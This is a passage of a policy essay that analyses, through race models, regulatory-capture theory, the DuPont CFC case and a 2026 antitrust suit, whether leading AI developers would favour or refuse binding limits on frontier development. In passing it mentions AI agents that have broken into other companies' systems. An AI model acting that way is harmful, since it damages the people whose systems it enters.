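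- Between 0.5 and 1, both are stable. Each firm paces if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race.
- Above 1, pacing is stable, and it no longer makes sense for both firms to race at all times.

Fudenberg and Koh do not include a regulator, but their results suggest when firms would want one. When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, two level firms both prefer pacing but may still be stuck in a race, so a rule that binds both would help them. Below 0.5, they would oppose the rule. For example, at an effective hazard of 0.3 and Fudenberg and Koh's discount rate of 3, racing is worth about 0.435 to each firm and pacing 0.400. Above 1, they have less need of a rule. Firms' support for binding limits should therefore be strongest when the danger is moderate.

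"Moderate" may still mean very dangerous, because the cutoffs are proportional to how quickly capability turns into profit. If a firm's profit rose 20% a year from its own racing and fell 10% a year from its rival's, the cutoffs would be hazards of 5% and 10% a year. At ten times those rates (the values above, with time measured in years), the firms would prefer to race unless they thought a disaster was more likely than not within about a year and a half. A boom in AI profits can therefore lead firms to oppose a common limit they would otherwise have welcomed.

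Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If *g* rises from ½ to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that races gains little over a threshold that moves almost as fast. More patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race.

The firms in this analysis care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted harm to society. Executives who expect to die in the disaster might prefer to slow down well below the cutoffs.

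### What it costs the leader to slow down alone

Most races have a leader, and in the stable pattern that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader chooses when to let the firm behind it catch up. The firm behind always races until it draws level. If the leader is near the safety threshold, it may hold back at once, or race a little further and then pause. If safety is far behind, the leader races forever, because it would give up too much growth by waiting and would still be exposed to the danger for a long time.

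Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle range. The leader is at the threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to half speed while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Slowing down first is worth 0.3396 times the leader's initial rate of profit, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore refuses to slow down, even though doing so would lower its payoff by only 1.5%.

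The same formulas give the value of other outcomes, including those under two rules that Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss. One rule holds only the leader to half speed, and the other holds both firms to half speed from the start. Each column uses that firm's initial profit as its unit, so figures can be compared within a column but not across columns.

| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
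| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Leader slows until the follower draws level, then both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| Leader slows until the follower draws level, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| A rule slows only the leader, and the follower races past it | 0.297 | 0.469 |
| A rule slows both from the start | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The leader ranks a rule on both firms first, the race second, and a rule on itself alone last, as the view claims. In the fourth row, the follower would earn almost the same whether it kept racing or stopped once it caught up, so the leader could hardly count on it to do either.

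The follower would also prefer the common rule to a race. But it would rather catch up first, because a rule that slows both firms from the start would keep it in second place. So although both firms want a limit, they can disagree about when it should begin.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about slowing down alone. In their analysis, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course gives its competitors a reason to slow down too. The outcome is just as good in Fudenberg and Koh's third row, where the follower responds to the leader's restraint by pacing. The outcome depends on whether the rival expects the restraint to last.

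So far there is little evidence of whether companies would accept limits that also bind their rivals. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei's first essay. These releases came before he announced the training delay, so they cannot show how Google responded to it. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") notes that Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

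### Capability that rivals cannot see

These calculations assume that each firm can see how capable its rival is, but developers use their best models internally before they release them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded to Amodei's essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Rivals could not tell from a slowdown of that kind what a company was building.

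Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys the result, after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing therefore gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

In the middle range of danger, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short. With the earlier values, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9. The maximum falls to about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, just above the lower cutoff, so firms with only a slight preference for pacing need to watch each other almost continuously.

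Anthropic said it would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, and it has a self-interested reason to do so. Evaluators could shorten the lag, and a firm that shows its rivals it is not cheating makes it safer for them to hold back. Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. But competition makes firms want to conceal their own progress as well as see their rivals'. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to hide.

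An evaluator might report that a firm is racing but have no power to stop it. A law could require every company to give evaluators access, and could punish those that refused. If firms are in the middle range, they should want both the requirement and the penalty, because each is protecting itself against the others.

### When a binding standard raises profits

In the race models, safety slows the firms down, but it may also attract customers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as a start-up building a medical screening tool. Each can invest in safety. A safer finished product earns more revenue, which the two share.

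In a simple version, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the firms split equally, and each firm pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Each firm weighs its own cost against its half of the revenue, so it adds 0.5 units, for a total of 1. Both would be better off if each added a full unit, but neither will do so alone, because its partner would collect half the extra revenue without sharing the extra cost.

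| Rule | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must ensure at least 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must reach 1 and specialist 2 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The middle row shows the backfiring effect named in the paper's title. Once the law obliges the specialist to reach 0.8, the developer can invest nothing and leave all the work to the specialist, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the law. If standards bind both firms at the right levels, neither can leave the work to the other, and both earn more. Each firm accepts the limit because it also binds its partner, and Laufer and colleagues call this kind of regulation a commitment mechanism.

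The firms in the study are business partners, but the view is about rivals. The result also depends on customers paying for safety. A buyer may pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but has little reason to pay extra so that strangers are less likely to suffer a cyberattack. When the harm falls on outsiders, a standard could cost both firms money, and they would then oppose it together. The study shows that firms can profit from a binding rule in some markets, but markets with large external harm are the least likely to be among them.

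### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes a common description of the AI race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The obvious remedy for such a dilemma is a rule with penalties.

Two equally matched sides can build superintelligence or pause. The winner gains *W* and the loser loses *W*, unless the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both sides *D*. Let *q* be the probability of losing control. A side that builds while the other pauses can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. If both pause, each gets 0. Breaking a joint pause is therefore a mistake when

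*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side gains by cheating on the pause whenever *q* is above 10%. The race is then a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so. They would need a way to check on each other, but in principle they would not need penalties.

This is a fair objection to the claim that only punishment can stop the race. It is much weaker against the claim that first movers would accept a common limit, since both sides prefer a joint pause in either game. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range has the same two stable outcomes as a stag hunt. A law requiring inspections would still help, even if its fines were small.

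The size of *D* depends on whose losses count. A ratio of nine suits someone who takes doom to mean everyone's death. A company that counts only money might consider its own destruction about as bad as victory is good, so that *D* equals *W*, and it would then cheat on a pause unless the risk were above 50%. Two companies with the same ratio of nine may also disagree about the risk. One that puts it at 5% would cheat, while one that puts it at 20% would not, and would want penalties that the first had reason to oppose.

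The view also fails outright if losing the race is less bad than winning it is good and the risk of doom is low enough, because both sides then prefer a race to a joint pause. A company that expects to do well from second place might have this preference and so reject any common limit.

Leaders and followers may also see the race differently. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, in which a two-player race can take four forms. Both sides may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear being the only one to do so, which is the situation that best suits a binding rule. In the fourth, which the preprint calls Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The first mover would then support a common rule and the follower would oppose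 it. According to the newspaper, the preprint finds that Subversion ends when the follower comes to fear catastrophe more, but that cutting off the follower's chips does not end it. If that is right, Amodei's export controls could slow China down without making it any more willing to sign.

### Support that costs nothing

A company can also endorse a limit because it expects it never to be adopted. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei within days of his September essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. A binding limit looked unlikely, so the executives could ask for one with little risk of having to obey it.

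Such support can be cheap. In the worked example, the developer would lose $1 billion if a law made it wait. If its endorsement made the law five percentage points more likely to pass, the endorsement would cost it $50 million on average. Favourable publicity before a sale of shares could easily be worth more.

Anthropic was preparing a public share sale at the time. The technology critic Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay it. He adds that Amodei compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors, although bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom a company admits voluntarily has no such power. Anthropic listed its shares in November. Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI said it would hold off on going public this year while it continued its safety work.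 This looks like a more costly choice, though a company can have several reasons to postpone a listing.

The September endorsements are therefore weak evidence. Amodei's November essay is somewhat stronger, because he asked for a specific waiting period and for regulators with the power to block his own company's models. He also did so when a law had become more likely, since Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, so Amodei risks fairly little by supporting one. Anthropic's delay in training is stronger evidence still, because the company gives up at least six weeks whether or not Congress acts.

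OpenAI has also done more than agree with an essay. It promised to admit evaluators and, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, took steps to slow its development of advanced models. The endorsements from Musk and Hassabis are much weaker evidence of what their companies would accept. A company's conduct on particular bills is a better test of the view, which would be hard to reconcile with a company praising pacing in general while opposing every actual bill.

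## The view that first movers favour limits that protect their lead

A company may ask for a limit because it expects the limit to hurt its rivals more. Once a developer has released its best model, it has already gained from going first. If a law then makes new models slower or more expensive to release, the followers must meet conditions that the first mover escaped. On this view, the first mover asks for the law and the followers resist it, which reverses the pattern on shared rivers.

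The same company should therefore oppose a limit before its release and welcome one afterwards.

### Raising rivals' costs

The mechanism comes from the economics of competition. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a dominant firm can hurt its competitors. The firm can set its price so low that they give up, but it loses money on its sales until they do. Or it can raise their costs, which soon leads them to produce less. The firm can then charge more or sell more straight away, even if none of them goes out of business.

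Regulation and wages can both be used to raise rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman observe that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing. Earlier, the economist Oliver Williamson described an industry-wide pay agreement that raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labour, than for large ones, which relied on machinery. According to Hviid and Olczak in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, his example came from a case against an American mining firm.

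In Salop and Scheffman's model, one large firm sets the price and many small firms follow. The large firm gains from a rule if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Let *k* be the amount the rule adds to the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and *m* their share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy *d*% less and the small firms supply *e*% more. For small changes, it follows from the model that the price rises by about

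*k* / (1 + *d*/(*me*)).

Suppose the small firms have 40% of the market, *d* is 0.5 and *e* is 2.5. A rule that adds $3 per unit to their costs then raises the price by $2. If the rule adds $1 per unit to the large firm's costs, that firm earns an extra $1 on every unit. But if customers have good alternatives and *d* is 5, the price rises by only 50 cents and the large firm earns 50 cents less on every unit.

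Salop and Scheffman add that a rule can raise an industry's profits even when it adds equally to everyone's costs. This happens only if newcomers cannot easily enter, customers keep buying, and the rule raises the cost of an extra unit more than it raises the average cost. The small firms might then gain too and would have no reason to object, so their objections are some evidence that they expect to lose.

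### A fixed cost that removes a competitor

An outside audit may cost much the same however many customers a company has. Hviid and Olczak note that the early theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost, by contrast, adds nothing to the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives companies little reason to raise prices. It helps a large company mainly by driving a smaller one out.

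Suppose a large AI company has 8 million subscribers and a small one has 2 million. Each subscriber brings in $100 a year more than they cost to serve. The small company has other costs of $180 million a year, which leaves it an annual profit of $20 million. A new law then requires every developer to spend $50 million a year on audits and security.

The small company would now lose $30 million a year, so it closes. If half its subscribers move to the large company, they bring it $100 million. The law costs the large company $50 million, so it gains $50 million overall. If only a quarter of the subscribers move, the large company breaks even.

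This depends on the small company being close to failure. If it had been earning $60 million before the law, it would stay in business with a profit of $10 million, and the large company would be $50 million worse off without losing a competitor. A first mover has little to gain from such a rule when its rivals are well funded, because the price of an audit is unlikely to put a company like Google or OpenAI out of business.

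### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants a law to hurt its rivals can rarely say so. Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how it might get the law anyway. Yandle, an economist, had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove expensive rules, but found that some were afraid he would succeed.

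Yandle's title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Yandle thought the most successful such schemes arise where the public has a serious concern, as it did with alcohol. According to the Cato Institute, he later concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it.

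In AI, the people who warn of catastrophe would be the Baptists and the leading developers the bootleggers. One person can be both, since an executive may sincerely fear a disaster and also see that a rule would help the company. We cannot tell from the theory which motive is stronger. The bootlegger's profit also does not prove the Baptist wrong about alcohol. Yandle later called his own theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

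The comparison with the bootlegger also fails because a Sunday closing law doesn't bind him, since he was already breaking the law, whereas a limit on all leading models would bind the developer that asks for it. That developer is more like a bar owner asking for Sunday closing. The owner might still gain if rival bars depended more on Sunday trade, but would have to give up some sales.

Yandle pointed out that protection can later become a burden. Regulation had sheltered the telephone company AT&T, but it also kept the company out of new businesses that its own inventions had helped create. AI changes faster than telephones did. If a leading developer wins a freeze but a rival overtakes it before the law takes effect, the freeze could keep that developer in second place.

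### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

DuPont is the best-known case of a company that opposed limits and later supported them. The American company was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The next year DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It then disputed the evidence and opposed regulation for about a decade. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and when its government proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped lead the industry's campaign against them.

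In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs. A year later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted a complete ban. In early March 1988 it rejected a request from three senators to honour its old promise. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase out production.

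DuPont already sold one less harmful chemical that could replace CFCs in some uses. The other main substitutes still needed safety tests and were not ready for sale. DuPont had studied them in the 1970s but cut back the work in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said they could reach the market in about five years under the right conditions. They would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless a law restricted CFCs.

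Historians disagree about how far the substitutes explain the change. On one account, CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits, and a global limit would move customers to more expensive chemicals on which DuPont had a head start. Some Europeans suspected this during the negotiations. On the opposing account, DuPont had no secret product ready, competitors such as Britain's ICI were developing the same chemicals, and DuPont mainly feared lawsuits and a strict American law that would not apply to foreign producers.

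DuPont knew about several of the substitutes while it was still fighting regulation, so they cannot fully explain why it changed its position. The science and the prospect of an American law had also changed. A company that wants an international rule because it fears a national one is behaving as the previous view predicts. The substitutes probably made the decision easier, since DuPont could hope to keep its customers after giving up the old product. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it had a safer kind of model to sell and a law restricted other kinds.

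### The objections of smaller developers

Smaller companies accused the AI leaders of seeking protection well before 2026. The Press Herald reported the reaction to President Biden's 2023 order, which called for government testing guidelines for AI models. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned against rules that only the largest firms could satisfy. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter of protest, which the heads of the AI companies Replit and Mistral signed. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, had told Congress that he supported licensing by an independent government body. Licensing can keep new competitors out, so his support for it fits the view better than general praise for regulation does.

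The argument returned after Amodei's essay of September 2026. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR, in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that in an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share".

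Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy". He thought it would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. The AI company Perplexity said scepticism was justified whenever a company asked for regulation that protected its market position.

Alvaro Bedoya has less obvious commercial reasons to object. He served under Biden on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law. He told NPR that when powerful companies lock up a market, smaller rivals can no longer compete on quality and must sell themselves to a larger company or close.

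The view predicts these objections from followers. The objections show that some followers expect to lose from a freeze, but they are weak evidence of what the leaders intend, because the speakers cannot see the leaders' motives and most have a business interest of their own.

Frosst's complaint also depends on whom the slowdown covers. A private agreement among the four largest developers would not bind Cohere and should help it, because Cohere could keep improving its models while the leaders slowed down. The agreement would hurt Cohere only if it spread to smaller companies, for instance if the government made it law or the leaders persuaded chip suppliers to enforce it. Bellamy's objection is easier to defend because he was describing a freeze on the whole industry.

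### The consumers' antitrust suit

Four customers have sued the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), over the alleged slowdown. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The Sherman Act is the main US law against agreements that restrict competition.

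The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They allege that Amodei proposed an agreement in an essay and that his rivals accepted it in public messages the same day, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). They also allege that the coordination began months earlier. They cite a July statement in which senior AI employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

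The customers accept that a company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They argue in their complaint, which CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes, that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. The suit therefore attacks a private agreement, not binding restraint. The customers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between companies controlled its safety.

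Several executives said they agreed with an essay, but their public exchange set no common speed and no penalty for exceeding it, so it is not obvious that they made an agreement that could be challenged. If they did agree to slow down, they run the legal risk that Holland & Knight described. But Legal 500 reports that another law firm, Vinson & Elkins, considers joint safety testing and sharing information about threats lawful. Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, agree that companies need no exemption to cooperate on safety.

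The companies nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request fits this view and the previous one equally well, because a company that wants to slow down without losing ground to its rivals needs the same exemption as one that wants to profit from a cartel.

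SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 27 October that the customers had asked the judge to refuse. By 16 November the judge had rejected the attempt to separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Legal 500 wrote on 19 November that the main question, whether the companies may agree to slow down, was still undecided.

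### Exempting small companies

Leading developers say regulation need not apply to small competitors, in answer to the charge that it would crush them. In 2023 Sam Altman said he supported regulation for established companies working on powerful models, but that governments should be careful not to damage competition, the Press Herald reported.

The result in the example of the two subscription companies would change if the law exempted developers with fewer than 3 million subscribers. The small company would keep its $20 million profit and stay in business, while the large company would pay $50 million and gain no customers. A first mover that wanted to remove small competitors would therefore oppose the exemption, so asking for one is evidence against that motive.

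Exemptions help a company less if it wants to grow. Just below 3 million subscribers, the small company would make a profit of almost $120 million. At 3 million, it would have to pay for audits, which would cut its profit to $70 million. It would need another half a million subscribers to recover the lost profit. The leader might welcome a rule that exempted companies too small to threaten it and slowed the one or two large enough to do so.

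A threshold can also depend on a model's capabilities instead of its number of users. This has a safety advantage, because a small company can release a dangerous model. But the Institute of Foundation Models, whose model is only six months behind the leaders, might soon cross a threshold set at today's frontier. Whether the rule protects the leaders would then depend on what it requires of companies that reach the threshold.

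### Freezing ranks and capping the frontier

People use "slowdown" for rules that have very different effects on followers. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some measure of capability, the follower's scores 95, and both normally improve by 10 points a year, so the follower is six months behind. The table shows where the two would be after a year.

| Rule | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
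| No rule | 110 | 105 |
| Nobody may improve | 100 | 95 |
| Everybody improves at half speed | 105 | 100 |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 |

Bellamy objects to the second row. Without a rule, his institute would match today's best models in six months, although the leaders would have better ones by then. Under a freeze, it could not match them while the freeze lasted. At half speed, it would take a year.

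A cap has the opposite effect, because it stops the leader and lets the follower draw level within six months. Followers should therefore support a cap, and a first mover that cares about its lead should oppose it. Fudenberg and Koh's model is similar, in that the leader gives up its lead if it waits for safety to catch up.

Amodei's pacing is closer to the half-speed row than to a freeze. His assurance that no commercial advantage would be lost should comfort a rival company only if that advantage belongs to American developers as a group. If each company keeps its own advantage, the followers are right to think they would stay behind.

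A cap could rise as safety research improved. Each time it rose, every company that had reached it would start from the same point. This would give followers a better chance than either a race or a freeze. It would also remove much of the reward for getting ahead, so a first mover that supported it would be hard to accuse of protecting its lead.

### New entrants and the leader's next model

The same law can limit both new entry and the leader's next release, but the first limit helps the leader's profit and the second hurts it. Suppose the leading model earns $5 billion a year until a rival matches it and $3 billion a year afterwards. The leader also has a new model ready that would earn another $4 billion a year.

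If a law makes newcomers wait a year for a licence but lets existing developers carry on, the leader keeps $2 billion that it would have lost to a rival, so it has good reason to support the law. If the law instead holds back all new models for a year, the leader still keeps the $2 billion but loses $4 billion because its own new models are delayed. It would oppose this law because it would end up $2 billion worse off.

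If the leader's next model is more than a year away, however, a one-year limit on all new models protects its current model without delaying the next. A first mover should therefore favour a general limit most strongly just after a release, and lose interest as its next model nears completion.

Anthropic released new models in November, and Amodei's second essay followed on the 30th. The timing is weak evidence that he wanted to protect Anthropic's lead, because he had made a similar appeal in September and the leading companies release models so often that almost any appeal will come soon after a release. The content of his proposal is better evidence of his motive. It would also restrain Anthropic's own next model and its internal research, which a company seeking only to keep newcomers out would have exempted.

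Anthropic's delay in training is even harder to explain as an attempt to protect its lead, because it gave followers a chance to catch up.

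## The view that first movers are right to refuse binding limits

Anthropic's six-week delay gave its rivals time, but it also makes customers wait longer for the next model. People who think first movers should refuse binding limits object first to that wait. They also argue that some dangers become apparent only in use, that a law cannot bind rivals abroad, and that early rules may be bad.

By late 2026, the first mover refusing binding limits was mostly the US government. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits or a global pact. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was still no new law.

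### Counting what users gain

In the worked example, early release is worth an extra 4 to the developer and causes expected harm of 12. Suppose it also gives users a benefit of 9, beyond what they pay. The total gain is then 13, 1 more than the harm. A rule that made the developer wait would therefore leave the world 1 worse off, rather than 8 better off as it did without the user benefit.

If the developer bears a quarter of the harm, it still gains 1 from early release. Everyone else, as a group, gains 9 and loses 9. But the users who gain may not be the people who are harmed, so some people who bear the risk would still want the rule even though it would do the world more harm than good.

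Let *B* be the benefit to users, *H* the expected harm, and *f* the fraction of that harm that a year's wait would remove. Waiting is better for the world when

*fH* > 4 + *B*.

So far, *f* has been 1 in the example. The developer's own share of the harm, *s*, does not appear because it affects what the developer will do, not whether early release is worthwhile.

With *B* at 9 and *f* at 1, release is better if expected harm is 12, and waiting is better if it is 14. Nobody can estimate the harm that precisely. The 4 is uncertain too. If half of it is profit that the developer takes from rivals, the world gains only the other 2. The total gain then falls to 11, and waiting is better even if expected harm is 12.

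### What delay costs users

In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a recorded conversation, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that AI could give many more people access to expertise and transform health care, education and law. He blames regulation, policy and poor infrastructure for many of the biggest barriers to these benefits. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a commercial reason to want fewer rules.

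Amodei accepts that delay does harm. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Collison, 2025), John Collison asked him whether the big risk was that bad regulation would slow progress and deprive people of the benefits. Amodei replied that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later.

However, *B* is only what users gain from having a model sooner, which may be a small part of what AI is worth. The economist Tyler Cowen, who favours light regulation, points out in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that inefficient, governmental and subsidised sectors make up much of the American economy and will be slow to use AI well. If a hospital's own procedures are holding it back, getting the model a few months later makes little difference to its patients. Criminals have no such procedures, so some of the harm could arrive before most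 of the benefit.

Mani Basharzad, a researcher at the Institute of Economic Affairs, wants governments to regulate the effects AI is having, not those it might have. According to Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026), he cites the economist John Cochrane's remark that AI is visible everywhere "except in productivity and labor statistics". The remark is a reasonable answer to a forecast of mass unemployment, but it makes it harder to also argue that a short delay would sacrifice large benefits, since these should eventually appear in the productivity figures. Those figures might not capture the benefits of free medical or legal advice, but they might not capture a growing risk of disaster either.

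A slowdown could also end the boom in AI investment and damage the wider economy, as a reader of Slow Boring feared. That would be a real cost of restraint, but the boom could end without any law if investors have overpaid for AI companies.

### Dangers that appear only in use

Laboratory tests cannot reproduce everything that millions of users will try. If a year of testing would reduce expected harm only from 12 to 9, early release is better even if users gain nothing from it, because the developer's gain of 4 exceeds the 3 in harm that testing would prevent.

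Developers can also overestimate a danger before release. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. The model looks primitive today. One false alarm about a weak model is a reason to ask for evidence, but we can infer little from it about models whose agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

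In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans found that the best speed of adoption depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly from real use, faster adoption generally lets them find and respond to harms sooner. The case for speed is stronger when society can stop using the technology if it proves harmful. Having someone willing to go first also helps, because companies may each hold back to learn from the other, as Choi and colleagues found.

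Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a more cautious result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns about the danger over time and should adopt the technology gradually, usually at an increasing pace. When the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly. A more capable system offers more benefit, but society also has more to lose if it depends on the system before discovering the danger.

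If the harm of 12 would build up evenly over a year, and the developer notices and fixes the problem after a month, the harm is only 1. If all of it came from one attack on the first day, nothing the developer learned afterwards would reduce it. The developer also cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Gans's argument therefore applies best to frequent, limited harms such as bad advice, and worst to the catastrophes that binding limits are mainly meant to prevent.

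Developers can also discover some dangers without releasing a model. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group, VandeHei and Allen report. The White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA.

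A developer can also learn from a small release, as Anthropic could when it gave Mythos to selected partners. A licensing authority could allow such trials and require evidence from them before a general release. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. Airlines learn much from experience, yet regulators make manufacturers certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. So the need to learn from use is a better argument against a ban than against a rule limiting how widely a company may release a model.

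### Rivals abroad

The US administration has relied most heavily on the contest with China to argue against binding limits. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, promising to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). A month later Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

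Trump kept to this position after Amodei's September essay. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes him as seeing AI as a contest with China and minimal regulation as a way to keep the American lead. He also disputed the danger, telling reporters that people who wanted guardrails were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*).

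If the harm won't happen, *H* is close to zero and the argument doesn't need China. It is also hard to believe both that AI is powerful enough to decide which country wins and that it couldn't do catastrophic damage. Someone might believe both because they trust American developers to keep control of their systems, but several of those developers now say they need help to do so.

In June 2026 David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, put the US lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it, according to Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, by Huang and Isaac, reports that in September he said companies that feared superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development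 Slowdown?*, likewise wants AI leaders to find their own solutions instead of turning to politicians. But a company may lose its place if it slows down alone, and an agreement among companies to slow down may break antitrust law.

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) makes the most detailed legal case against a treaty. McBride and Thierer expect states to cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and they think no AI safety agreement will ever bind illiberal countries. Nuclear weapons often require rare, expensive or bulky components, so it is possible to monitor compliance. To check an AI model, inspectors would probably need its code and training data, which companies and governments have strong reasons to keep secret. Rivals could then use an American limit to catch up with the United States or overtake it. McBride and Thierer quote Cowen's conclusion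 that the United States has "no real choice other than to try to stay ahead of them".

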